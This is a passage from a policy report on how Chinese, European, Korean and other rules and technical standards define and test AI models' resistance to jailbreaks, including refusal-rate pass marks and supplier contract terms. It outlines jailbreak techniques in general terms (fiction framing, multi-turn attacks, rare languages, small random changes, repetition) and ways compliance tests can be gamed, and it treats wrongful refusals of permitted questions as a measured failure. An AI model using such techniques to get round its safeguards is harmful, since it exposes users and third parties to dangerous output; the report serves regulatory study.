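| Generated content, checked by keywords or classifiers | The same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers qualify |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

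The 90% mark is in the standard's main text, while the sample sizes and the two refusal rates are in an annex of reference methods. On refusals, the main text requires only that the model refuse questions that are plainly extreme or plainly seek illegal content, and answer all others. The standard's predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), included the same figures in its main text as requirements for the assessment. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafted both documents.

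The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a company with a weak model cannot pass by adding a strict output filter. The result is also a poor indicator of how the finished service would perform, which is presumably one reason officials ask for the account with filters on.

### One assessment, from sample to result

For example, a company wants to launch a text chatbot in Chinese and English. Its staff draw 1,000 questions from the first bank, read the chatbot's answers, and find a listed risk in 64 of them, so 93.6% qualify. A classifier then checks the answers to another 1,000 random questions and flags 88, so 91.2% qualify. The model has passed both content tests.

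Next the staff draw 300 questions from the bank the model should refuse and 300 from the bank it should answer. The model refuses 288 (96%) of the first set, where the minimum is 285. But it also refuses 21 (7%) of the second set, where the limit is 15. Under the annex, any one failing result makes the whole section on model output non-compliant, so the model fails because it refuses too many questions it should answer.

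The company retrains the model to refuse fewer questions. The new version wrongly refuses only 11, but it refuses only 282 (94%) of the questions it should refuse, so it fails again. A third version refuses 287 of the questions it should refuse and 13 that it should answer, still scores above 90% on content, and passes.

The upper limit on refusals is the best feature of this test. Neither Article 55 nor the American state laws limit wrongful refusals.

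The company records the result in its assessment report. Under TC260's 2024 rules, it could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency, and had to mark each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence or reasons. If it did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the people responsible for the assessment and the people responsible for the assessment's legal aspects all had to sign. If it failed a provision, it could still complete the report by describing what it had done so far and how it planned to meet the requirement, and the overall conclusion would be that it met the requirements "partially". The final standard leaves out these rules on signatures and conclusions.

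### What a passing model can still do

Under the standard, a model may pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000, and all bad answers count equally, whether they contain an unfair generalisation about people from one province or incitement to terrorism.

The bad answers may also be concentrated in one subject. The bank of questions to refuse needs only 20 questions on each of its 17 risks. If it contains 500 questions, including 20 on terrorism and extremism, a model that answers all 20 and refuses the rest has a refusal rate of 96% on the full bank. It would usually pass on a random sample of 300. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but 20 questions would be far too few to measure the refusal rate for a single risk.

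The company also writes the questions, within these limits on number and subject, so two companies can both report 96% after asking questions of very different difficulty. A company may also draw any number of samples before it reports one, and with samples of 300, a model just below the pass mark will sometimes pass by luck.

The official tests partly make up for these weaknesses, because the company doesn't know the questions in advance. Bit Wise found no official account of what the testers ask, though all the insiders agreed that controlling content was the top priority. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good.

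### Plain requests or jailbreaks?

The standard specifies how many questions each bank must contain and which risks the questions must cover, but not how they should be asked. A company could meet every numerical requirement with plain requests, such as "Write a leaflet that encourages hatred of this ethnic group". It would not have to test the same request disguised as a scene in a novel, spread over ten messages or translated into a rare language.

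The wording on refusals also suggests that companies don't have to test for jailbreaks. The model must refuse questions that "obviously induce" illegal content, but effective jailbreaks often aren't obvious. A company may include jailbreaks, and a careful one would, but they would lower its score on a test it must pass.

Other provisions do cover attacks, but they set no pass marks. SAMR suggests that developers keep a bank of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs", and use it to improve the model and retest it after every update. Such a bank is close to a collection of working jailbreaks. But it is only an example of a suitable measure, and an assessor would check whether the company has records of such work, not how often the attacks succeed.

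Companies must also monitor inputs for malicious attacks, including injection and adversarial attacks. The assessor looks for a monitoring system, a detection plan and logs, so a company with well-kept logs and a poor detector could pass this check. Companies must repeat their safety assessment after an important update. This would detect a general weakening of refusals, but not necessarily a new weakness to jailbreaks.

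The rules on suspending users may slow an attacker more. In its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to act, for example by suspending the service, when a user entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in one day. An attacker who needed 1,000 attempts and kept to four a day to avoid suspension would take 250 days on one account. The 2025 standard keeps the principle but lets each provider choose the number, which it must announce to users. Both versions depend on the provider recognising the attempts, which it may fail to do when a request is disguised.

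### Political speech

Chinese safeguards must block some speech that is lawful in most democracies. Article 4 of the Chinese central government's measures prohibits content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with terrorism, violence and obscenity. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* cites a Financial Times report that officials ask models many politically sensitive questions, including some about President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that passing the test took months of trial and error.

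A user in Beijing who gets a chatbot to criticise the Communist Party may therefore have jailbroken it in the same sense as a user who gets a recipe for a toxin. The developer cannot pass the tests by making the model refuse all political questions, because the bank of questions the model has to answer must include some on China's political system, its history, and its heroes and martyrs. The answers must not contain any of the listed risks.

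This limits what a foreign regulator can learn from a Chinese pass. A model may have earned its score largely on political and discriminatory content, while developers in Europe and the United States worry far more about weapons and cyberattacks. None of the 31 risks specifically concerns help with biological or chemical weapons, though such help might fall under terrorism or other illegal content. The final standard omits a sentence from the 2024 document instructing providers to pay attention to the use of AI to write malware or create such weapons, and to models that might deceive people or copy themselves.

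### Later Chinese frameworks and tests

TC260 addressed these dangers again in September 2025, in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) find that the framework shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and the loss of human control over AI. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life. The framework guides companies and future standards, but it does not add a jailbreak test to the assessment before launch.

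The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, invites companies to submit models for evaluation and gives them certificates. Its first tests, in 2024, covered safeguards against adversarial attacks, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Participation is optional, and the institute has published most of its results without naming the models.

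One of those results shows how much the choice of questions matters. The institute found that "inducement attacks" raised harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 by 200%, tripling it. A model that gave harmful answers to 4% of plain questions would pass the 90% test, but it would fail if the same attacks tripled that rate to 12%. The national standard lets the company decide whether to test with plain questions or with attacks.

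ChinAI also summarizes an interview with Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law who helped draft the standard. According to the summary, Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on prompt reports to the government.

More legislation is coming, though it is too early to say whether it will deal with jailbreaks. *人工智能月刊* (2026), the July bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that new measures on services that imitate human companions had taken effect, and that the state's planning agency wanted to speed up work on a general AI law. It also reports that the CAC had acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against misuse. Where no other law applies, penalties under the 2023 measures start with warnings and orders to correct the problem,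 but can extend to suspension of the service, which a company may fear more than a fine.

### South Korea, Britain, Japan and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places safety duties on companies whose AI systems were trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the government set by decree. California uses the same threshold, and the EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of it. Companies above the Korean threshold must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, maintain a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

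The Act does not mention adversarial testing, so a duty to test against jailbreaks has to be inferred, as in California. The inference is somewhat stronger in Korea because the Act requires the company to mitigate the risk, not merely to follow its own published plan. But the sanctions are weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and a company that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it disobeys an order to correct the problem. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

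The United Kingdom has relied on voluntary agreements. Its AI Security Institute has been able to test leading models before release because their developers gave it access, and a company that disliked the institute's findings could stop cooperating. In July 2024 the government announced that it would legislate for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

At a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats. The commitments refer to attacks more directly than the Korean Act does, but there is no penalty for breaking them.

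Japan and Singapore mainly offer guidance and tools. Japan's AI Safety Institute has published a guide to red-teaming, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation provides Project Moonshot, a free toolkit that companies can use to attack their own applications. A comparison by Tech Jacks Solutions lists no mandatory filing before launch in either country. A small company may well learn more from a good toolkit than from a vague statute, but companies can ignore both the guide and the toolkit.

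### Pass marks and open-ended duties

A small regulator will find it much easier to check a Chinese company's result than to challenge a jailbreak test under Article 55. An official who doubts the Chinese result can ask for the 300 questions and answers and count the refusals. The company may dispute whether a particular answer was a refusal, but not whether 281 out of 300 is enough. Under Article 55, an official who thinks a test was too easy has to explain what a better one would have looked like, and the company can reply with its own experts.

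The fixed mark also has a drawback, because the company is allowed to stop once it reaches it. A developer that has reached 95% on plain questions has little reason under the standard to look for the disguised request that works every time. Under an open-ended duty, the AI Office can object that no serious attacker would ask plain questions, and it can expect more next year if attackers have improved. Whether it does will depend on its staff and its willingness to challenge developers, and until then a European developer may get by with an easy test.

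The 95% figure suits some harms better than others. If a chatbot answers one rude question in twenty, its developer can reasonably launch it and improve it later. But if a model gives real help with one in twenty requests for a biological weapon, an attacker can get that help by trying repeatedly. For the worst harms, a threshold measured in hours of expert effort would make more sense, but someone would have to keep raising it as automated attacks became easier to run.

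In practice, China uses both published pass marks and official tests. The pass marks screen out poor models with little effort, and the official tests let the CAC use its discretion over the rest. Europe could do the same without the political content by setting a minimum test that every provider must pass and keeping Article 55 as the duty to go further. Unlike China's minimum, Europe's would have to cover jailbreaks.

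## Which terms are undefined, and do standards define them?

A minimum jailbreak test for Europe would need agreed definitions, but the AI Act and the Code of Practice supply few of them. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al.) has a glossary of 35 terms, which defines "including", "near miss" and "scaling law" but not jailbreaking, adversarial testing or robustness. A company needs definitions of those three terms to decide how hard it must attack its own safeguards.

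Technical standards could fill the gaps, and several exist or are nearly finished. But most require or recommend testing without specifying the test or the result a company must reach.

### When providers define best practice

The glossary does define the terms that set the Code's standard of quality. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept at the time as those that "best assess and mitigate systemic risks". The "state of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and goes beyond best practice. A measure is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose, and a company may meet that standard through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

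Best practice is therefore a matter of opinion among the companies that have to follow it. Suppose twelve providers are subject to Article 55. Eleven test their safeguards with single prompts from a fixed list and consider this the best available method, while the twelfth hires experts who attack over many turns. Single-prompt testing is then best practice, even if an academic proves that it misses most successful attacks, until the providers agree. The definition doesn't specify how many providers must agree, or how an outsider would find out what they accept, since much of their testing is confidential.

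This circularity matters less for tests than for safeguards. Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" when they assess their safeguards, so a company would have to match a competitor's testing method if that method is at the forefront of research. The safeguards themselves only have to be "appropriate", and following best practice can meet that standard. A company might therefore have to test its filter with the newest attacks, even if the filter is no better than its competitors' filters.

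The drafters limited this in two ways. First, they acknowledge in a recital that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Second, they define "including" in the glossary so that whatever follows the word is a minimum, and Measure 5.1 calls for safeguards that are appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". A filter that is not sufficiently robust is therefore not appropriate, however many providers use it. But the glossary does not define "sufficiently robust".

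Signatories must also keep track of their reasons for relying on a particular best practice or more advanced method, and the AI Office can ask for them. Over time, the Office could learn from these reasons what providers accept. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also describes a taskforce of signatories that the AI Office chairs to make the application of the Code more coherent. Shared meanings might develop there too, and it would be a sensible place to agree on what a jailbreak test must contain, although its members are the companies that would have to run the test.

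### What counts as a jailbreak or an adversarial test?

NIST (2025) offers the most useful vocabulary. Its taxonomy includes a glossary and classifies attacks by when they happen in a system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. But the taxonomy is voluntary, as is NIST's separate generative AI profile, AI 600-1, which suggests red-teaming among many other actions.

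A finished standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), comes close to defining jailbreaking. It defines an "adversarial attack" as an attempt to manipulate a model with "specially crafted inputs" so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. Most jailbreaks fit this definition. But a user who types the same plain request 50 times hasn't crafted anything, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that repetition alone often works. A tester who took ETSI's definition literally could leave out all of those successes.

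The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting *prEN 18282*, a security standard for high-risk AI systems. Its list of terms has no entry for jailbreaks. It defines an "adversarial example" as an input with a small change from what the system would normally expect, such as an image with artificial noise. This covers best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes small random changes to a request, but not a user who pretends to be writing a novel. "Direct prompt injection" fits jailbreaks better. The draft defines it as crafted input with instructions that an attacker gives directly to a system to make it behave "contrary to its intended use".

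The draft supports Article 15 of the AI Act, and that definition may help settle whether the article's "unauthorised third parties" can include a system's own users. CEN-CENELEC distinguishes indirect prompt injection from direct by noting that, in the indirect kind, the user does not supply the instructions during the interaction. This implies that users can carry out direct prompt injection. A loan applicant who argues a bank's chatbot out of its lending criteria would then count as an attacker.

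Another standard covers prompt injection but largely ignores the people a jailbreak usually harms. ISO/IEC (2026), the partnership of two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026 as guidance on security threats to AI systems. It covers at least a dozen threats with about a page of advice on each, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary on a specialist website. According to the commentary, these are threats to the system's owner. Hackers who misuse a chatbot to learn new techniques threaten other people, and the standard does not address them. A company could follow the standard and protect its model and training data without learning whether the model would help somebody make a toxin.

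It is also unclear how little a developer can do and still call it adversarial testing. Samwald and colleagues list "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing" among their examples of model evaluation. Red-teaming evidently counts, but running a list of last year's jailbreaks might too. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which examined real exercises and the research literature, asked whether red-teaming was concrete enough to structure regulation around or a vague practice "better suited to rallying than to rule-making". Legislators have since written adversarial testing into law without settling what it requires.

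### Which attacker must a tester imagine?

NIST's categories would make a good template for describing an attacker, but someone still has to supply the details. For example, someone attacking a model that could help make a toxin might want working instructions. This attacker might have a chemistry degree, two accounts and a month of evenings, but no ability to retrain the model. They might have read published research on jailbreaks but not know how the developer's filters work.

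An attacker's knowledge of the system's defenses could alone change a test's result. For instance, an attacker who knows that a filter checks only English text will ask for the answer in another language. Two testers who both claim to have simulated "a skilled attacker" may therefore have run very different tests.

The Code specifies how capable the thieves who might steal a model's weights are, but lets signatories define the attacker in a jailbreak test through their own scenarios. ETSI also lets the company define the attacker, through threat modelling, an exercise in which developers and operators work out who might attack their system and how. It gives three examples of AI-specific attacks: data poisoning, which corrupts the training data, and model inversion and membership inference, which reveal information about that data. None of these is a jailbreak, so a company that considered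 only the examples would overlook jailbreaking.

CEN-CENELEC's draft is more promising here because its adversarial testing requirements include one clause on identifying the relevant attacks and another on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. If the final standard keeps both, providers of high-risk systems will at least have to address the attacker's knowledge when planning tests.

A benchmark implicitly defines what an attacker can do, because its attacker is limited to what its developers have prepared. *AILuminate Security*, by Goel, Parrish and colleagues, introduced version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI. One part uses text attacks, and the other uses attacks that combine text with an image. By MLCommons's own account, this version works only in English and with single-turn conversations, so its attacker never follows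 up on a refusal.

Cisco criticises this benchmark and two others for this reason, arguing that they systematically understate the risk from attackers who keep trying. Cisco sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in finding more danger. But its own comparison of single prompts with longer conversations supports the criticism, at least for most of the models it tested.

### The bare model or the finished product?

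Samwald and colleagues' definition of "model" clarifies what signatories must test more than Article 55 does. One model may have many versions, including versions with different safeguards. For risk assessment, the word covers all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. A signatory that sells a filtered model and keeps an unfiltered one for its own researchers therefore can't test only the one that gives the more convenient result.

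The chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but according to its recitals the two are hard to separate. The assessment should consider the system architecture and other software that the signatory can reasonably foresee may surround the model, because they can affect how well the safeguards work. A developer that expects customers to switch off an optional filter should therefore consider the effects of switching it off.

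ETSI divides responsibility for testing more clearly. In its standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A developer shall ensure that any model, application or system it releases has been tested as part of a security assessment. The "system operator", the company that puts the system into service, shall also test it before deployment, with the developer's support. In the earlier example of an Irish bank's chatbot built on an American developer's model, the developer would test the model, and the bank would test the chatbot with the bank's own instructions and filter settings in place.

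Under the standard, the developer *should* share its test findings with the bank but is not required to, so it can withhold its jailbreak results and still conform. But if it identifies a security threat it cannot resolve, it *shall* tell the operator, who *shall* inform the users. A universal jailbreak that the developer has tried and failed to fix would seem to qualify. This may be the most valuable provision in the document for the bank, because it depends on what the developer knows, not on how it chose to test.

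### How much resistance is enough?

ETSI requires developers and operators to design systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks". This can hardly mean all attacks, since no leading chatbot would then conform. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it attacked. ETSI also recognises that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a company applies, and it lets operators consider cost and "their corporate risk tolerance" when choosing controls. Two companies with the same chatbot and the same test results could therefore both conform, even if one fixes a jailbreak and the other accepts it.

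The CEN-CENELEC draft goes further in its stated scope, which includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal. One clause covers acceptance criteria for tests, but it takes up less than a page, so it is unlikely to set numerical levels for systems as different as a loan assessor and a medical device. The draft also allows a provider to use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies them in its technical documentation. This flexibility is reasonable while the techniques are immature, but it leaves part of the judgement to the provider.

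MLCommons' benchmark is the closest thing to a common test. It keeps the hazard list and grading method of the consortium's earlier safety benchmark, which measures how safely a system responds without an attack. The new benchmark adds attacks, and MLCommons measures resilience by how far the score falls.

The fall in the share of safe answers from plain to disguised requests can mislead on its own. Suppose one system answers 98% of plain requests and 88% of disguised ones safely, and for another the figures are 70% and 65%. The second system has the smaller fall, but it gives unsafe answers to 35% of disguised requests, almost three times the first system's 12%. A regulator or customer would need both scores, and MLCommons reports both.

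The grades in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which gives the results for text, are also relative. No system earned the top grade, "Excellent". Three earned "Very Good", which means they did somewhat better than a reference system. Whether that is good enough for a bank or a school depends on how good the reference system is.

For now, these results have little practical use outside research. MLCommons tested publicly available systems from leading vendors but removed the names, so customers cannot use the grades to choose a supplier. It also warns that its graders' error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. It planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of 2026, but in June its website still listed the benchmark as a draft release of version 0.5.

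ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, does not set a level of resistance to jailbreaking. It has 38 controls, on subjects such as data governance and suppliers, but no technical security controls, according to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*. Accredited bodies certify companies against the standard. A certificate is evidence that a company has a process for managing the risks of its AI, but not that anyone tried to jailbreak its model or that the model resisted.

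MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* proposes connecting its benchmark to management systems of this kind. A company would set a resilience target, improve its safeguards, rerun the benchmark to see whether the improvements worked, and act on the findings. This would make part of the process measurable, although the company would still choose its own target.

Cisco has suggested more specific rules, under which developers would publish attack success rates for each family of attack with every release and hold back a model that had become weaker in the most important categories. They would also send a model for manual review if attack success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points between kinds of attack. By Cisco's figures, GPT-5.4 would need such a review, because the attack success rate was about 22 points higher in longer conversations than with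 single prompts. But a model that failed half the time in both settings would have no gap, so the rule can't serve as a pass mark.

The ranking in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests another kind of threshold, the price an attacker would have to pay for a reliable jailbreak. No standard or law has adopted a threshold of this kind. Among official rules, only China's still set numerical thresholds, in the form of refusal rates, and companies there can meet them without testing any jailbreaks.

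### When does an old test expire?

Under the Code, a signatory may have to revisit its assessment even if its model has not changed. One ground for updating the Model Report is a development that materially improves "the state of the art of model evaluation methods". The glossary defines the state of the art by reference to the forefront of research, which includes work by universities and government institutes. If a public laboratory publishes a much better way to find jailbreaks, a signatory may therefore have reason to doubt an earlier test that found none, even if other providers have not accepted the new method.

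The Code also sets some fixed requirements. Signatories must review their whole Framework at least every 12 months after release. They must also run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life at "trigger points" they choose themselves, such as after a certain amount of time or training, or before they give more users access. A company that chose only training milestones would have no trigger points after release, but would still have to monitor the model. For a company's most capable models, the report due every six months also requires a new full assessment, unless an exception applies, such as when the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed.

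ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again, but it does not define "major". A developer might turn off a model's reasoning mode by default to save money and regard the change as minor, but Cisco's results for Grok 4.1 Fast suggest that this could make the service much easier to jailbreak.

ETSI does require developers and operators to repeat their threat modelling and risk management when they introduce or change a setting that creates a security risk. But they could meet this requirement by analysing the change, without attacking the model again. ETSI also recommends logging changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) and other configuration. An auditor could compare this log with the test dates to see how much had changed since anyone last tried to break the safeguards.

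CEN-CENELEC's draft contains a clause on which events in a system's life should lead to testing. The clause would be most useful if it listed the changes that always require a new jailbreak test, such as new weights, weaker filters or different default settings. Without a list, companies will disagree about whether small changes, which are the most frequent, require a new test.

### What can the rules ask of an open-weight model?

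A jailbreak score reveals little about a model that anyone can download, because an attacker can retrain it until it stops refusing. Samwald and colleagues account for this by naming fine-tuning attacks alongside jailbreaking and listing "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a possible source of systemic risk. Their definition of a model also includes versions with few or no safeguards, and an open-weight model may become such a version within days of its release.

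For a model that would be dangerous without its refusals, a signatory must either show that the refusals can survive retraining or rely on other measures. The Code's examples include filtering dangerous material out of the training data and not offering the weights for download initially. Testing before release matters more for a downloadable model than for a hosted service, because if the risk turns out to be unacceptable, the signatory can stop offering the download but can't get back the copies that people already have.

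The Code does not specify how much fine-tuning a model's refusals must withstand. One developer might test this by fine-tuning the model on 100 examples of harmful answers for an afternoon, and another by using 10,000 examples for a week. Both could truthfully report that they had tested a fine-tuning attack. A standard could fix this fairly easily by requiring developers to state the number of examples and the amount of computing used, even if it set no minimum for either.

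ETSI says only that some of its provisions for developers are "less applicable" to open-source models, and refers readers to a separate guide. Some of these provisions are obvious, such as limits on the number of requests a user can send, which developers can enforce on their own service but not on a copy running on an attacker's computer. Developers can still test open-source models before release.

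The standard also requires companies that adopt someone else's released model to re-run its evaluations before using it. This is a good rule for a hospital that downloads a model to summarise patient records, but it does nothing about a person who downloads the same model to misuse it. Only the original developer could have taken precautions against that.

### What does a standard change in law?

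Companies usually follow standards by choice, but in the EU, following a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. This presumption applies only once the EU's Official Journal lists a reference to the standard. After a standard is published, the European Commission reviews it against the AI Act and submits it for reference only if satisfied.

According to the Council of the EU's *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act*, the standards that CEN and CENELEC are preparing at the Commission's request help companies meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Irish bank may eventually be able to rely on prEN 18282 if its chatbot assesses loan applicants. The developer of the underlying model cannot use it to gain a presumption of conformity under Article 55, because the Commission has not requested a standard for general-purpose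 models. A signatory of the Code may be able to rely on international standards where they cover the Code's provisions, but the existing standards cover very little about jailbreaks.

Even high-risk systems do not yet benefit from the security standard, prEN 18282. Its public enquiry began in May 2026, more than eight months late, and publication is due in January 2027. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists it as still under development and lists EN 18286, a standard on quality management, as published.

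To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure for AI standards. If the enquiry has a positive outcome, they can skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, its first edition may not define a jailbreak, even if someone has objected to the omission.

ETSI's standard is further along, since national bodies had until September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. But it does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It also depends on a companion document on assessing whether a company conforms, which ETSI was still working on in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI cites many other publications, including the AI Exchange, a guide from the software security organisation OWASP, but only for information,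 so a company can conform without using OWASP's guide.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it prescribes | Level of resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Voluntary; signatories can use it to show compliance | A process that includes adversarial tests | Each signatory sets its own |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Final, voluntary guidelines | Vocabulary and descriptions of attacks | None |
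| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published; companies can obtain certification | A management process | None |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published as guidance | Advice on individual threats | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published European standard | A process that includes security testing | "Withstand" attacks, with no figure |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | A process and tests for high-risk systems | A clause on acceptance criteria |
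| MLCommons v0.5 | Draft release | A specific test | Grades relative to a reference system |

California and New York require large developers to address standards in their safety frameworks, but neither state requires a developer to adopt a particular standard.

How much the standard matters then depends on what the developer writes. In the earlier example of two developers, Birch, which prefers vague wording, could write that it "monitors relevant standards", and would break that promise only by ignoring them. If Alder, which makes specific promises, undertook to conform to ETSI's standard, the attorney general could enforce each "shall" in it. The standard's recommendations, including those to use independent testers and to test again after a major update, would not be enforceable unless Alder promised separately to follow them.

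### Should the law be more precise?

The best argument for leaving terms undefined is that fixed tests go out of date and developers can train for them. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret to avoid helping criminals, and this secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train for the prompts. But it also means that a developer with a poor grade cannot check whether the attacks were fair, and a regulator has to trust the people who wrote them.

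The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, 2024) advised NIST that guidelines for evaluation should focus on "desired outcomes", which would make them demanding without prescribing methods. For jailbreaks, this might mean requiring that a trained chemist, given a month, cannot get substantial help with a nerve agent, and letting testers decide how to check. Testers would have to update their tests as attacks improved, under the same requirement.

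The argument against undefined terms is that they let developers judge themselves. A company can choose a weak attacker, test only single prompts, decide that the result is "sufficiently robust", and document all this properly. A regulator who disagrees has no agreed definition to cite. Article 55 of the EU AI Act offers some protection by requiring every provider of a model with systemic risk to use tests that reflect the state of the art, though providers can dispute what the state of the art is.

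The argument about ageing is convincing for only some of the missing terms. A list of attacks may be useless within months, but a definition of a jailbreak need not change with each new attack. The same is true of a standard form for describing the attacker, or a rule that testers must record which version and filters they attacked. CEN-CENELEC could add all three to prEN 18282 by its second edition without deciding how safe a model has to be.

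Engineers on a standards committee can explain how to measure the effort an attacker needs to get a model's help with a biological weapon, and how many legitimate questions the model refuses because of its safeguards. But they have no special authority to decide how much effort to require or how many of those refusals to accept. Legislators in Europe and the American states have so far left that decision largely to developers, subject to any objections a regulator is willing to make.

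## What do suppliers' standard contracts say?

Developers decide how much resistance to jailbreaking is enough, but they do not promise their business customers any particular level of it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models "as is", hold customers responsible for their own users, and limit their liability for most claims to a year's fees. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft do offer an indemnity against some copyright claims, meaning they promise to defend the customer and pay what it owes. A customer can lose this protection because of a jailbreak. Microsoft's indemnity is unusual because it can depend on whether the customer tested its own product and kept the report.

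Suppliers change their terms often. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, records that OpenAI's current Services Agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. The previous version, from May 2025, may still govern orders that both parties signed before the change. ConductAtlas reports that the 2026 agreement, like the previous one, does not guarantee that OpenAI will correct defects. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have applied since June 2025. Google (2025) dated its general cloud terms 13 October 2025, and ConductAtlas reports that Google extended their restrictions on use to AI agents in October 2026.

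### What suppliers promise about safeguards

In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's only warranty about its services is that they will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". The term includes documentation that OpenAI makes publicly available, so a customer could argue that it covers system cards. If a system card described a filter for biological requests and OpenAI had switched the filter off, the customer would have a reasonable claim. A successful jailbreak alone would not support a claim, because reporting a high refusal rate in a system card is not a promise that the next attack will fail. Anthropic gives no warranty about how its services perform.

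| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty about performance | The service will match its documentation | None |
| Warranty of resistance to jailbreaks | None | None |
| Reports available to customers | Security audit reports, once a year on request | Security certifications and audit reports |
| Notice of changes to the terms | At least 30 days for material changes, with exceptions | 30 days, with exceptions |
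| Specific promise of notice when safeguards weaken | None | None |
| Usual limit on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | The same |
| Limit for beta services | No liability | $1,000, or the previous 12 months' fees if lower |

The suppliers' security commitments mostly concern customers' data. In its *Data processing addendum*, OpenAI promises "reasonable and appropriate" measures to protect that data, and Google makes a similar promise. Neither promise covers what a user can get the model to produce.

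Customers can get audit reports on a supplier's controls, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's standard terms entitle them to the results of jailbreak tests. Anthropic offers SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls, such as limits on who can read stored data, worked over a period of months. OpenAI's audits covered its security policies, procedures and controls. For evidence of jailbreak resistance, most customers have to rely on what the supplier publishes.

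A customer may not learn that a safeguard has become weaker. OpenAI must notify customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they may then leave. But a looser filter lets the model answer more requests, so OpenAI could argue that the service now does more. Customers may also leave if OpenAI materially weakens its security measures as a whole. However, that clause does not require OpenAI to tell them about the change, and they must give notice within five business days of the update.

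Google promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service or "associated material functionality" without a similar replacement. That might cover the complete removal of a safety filter, but probably not a change in how strict the filter is. Google also makes an exception for changes that address a material security risk, which is sensible because a year is too long to wait before blocking a new jailbreak.

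Customers have the least protection when they use a supplier's newest features. OpenAI states that its beta services have not had the same security measures and auditing as its other services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* provide no indemnity for beta services. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* instead restrict preview products to evaluation and testing, unless Google agrees otherwise in writing.

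### What customers must do

The customer's duties are more specific. OpenAI's customers must not bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations" or permit their end users to do so. Customers are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, including what the public does through their products.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, prohibits intentionally bypassing guardrails, for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". It applies to anyone who submits inputs, including a shopper who uses a chatbot on another company's website and may never have heard of Anthropic.

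These rules make it awkward for a customer to test its own product. A bank can only find out how easily its chatbot can be jailbroken by trying to jailbreak it, and on a literal reading of Anthropic's terms, it needs permission first. Google's Gemini terms also forbid attempts to bypass its protective measures, and OpenAI's clause makes no exception for testing. A supplier might not object to sensible tests, but a careful customer should get written permission, particularly before an automated attack that could look like abuse and get the account suspended.

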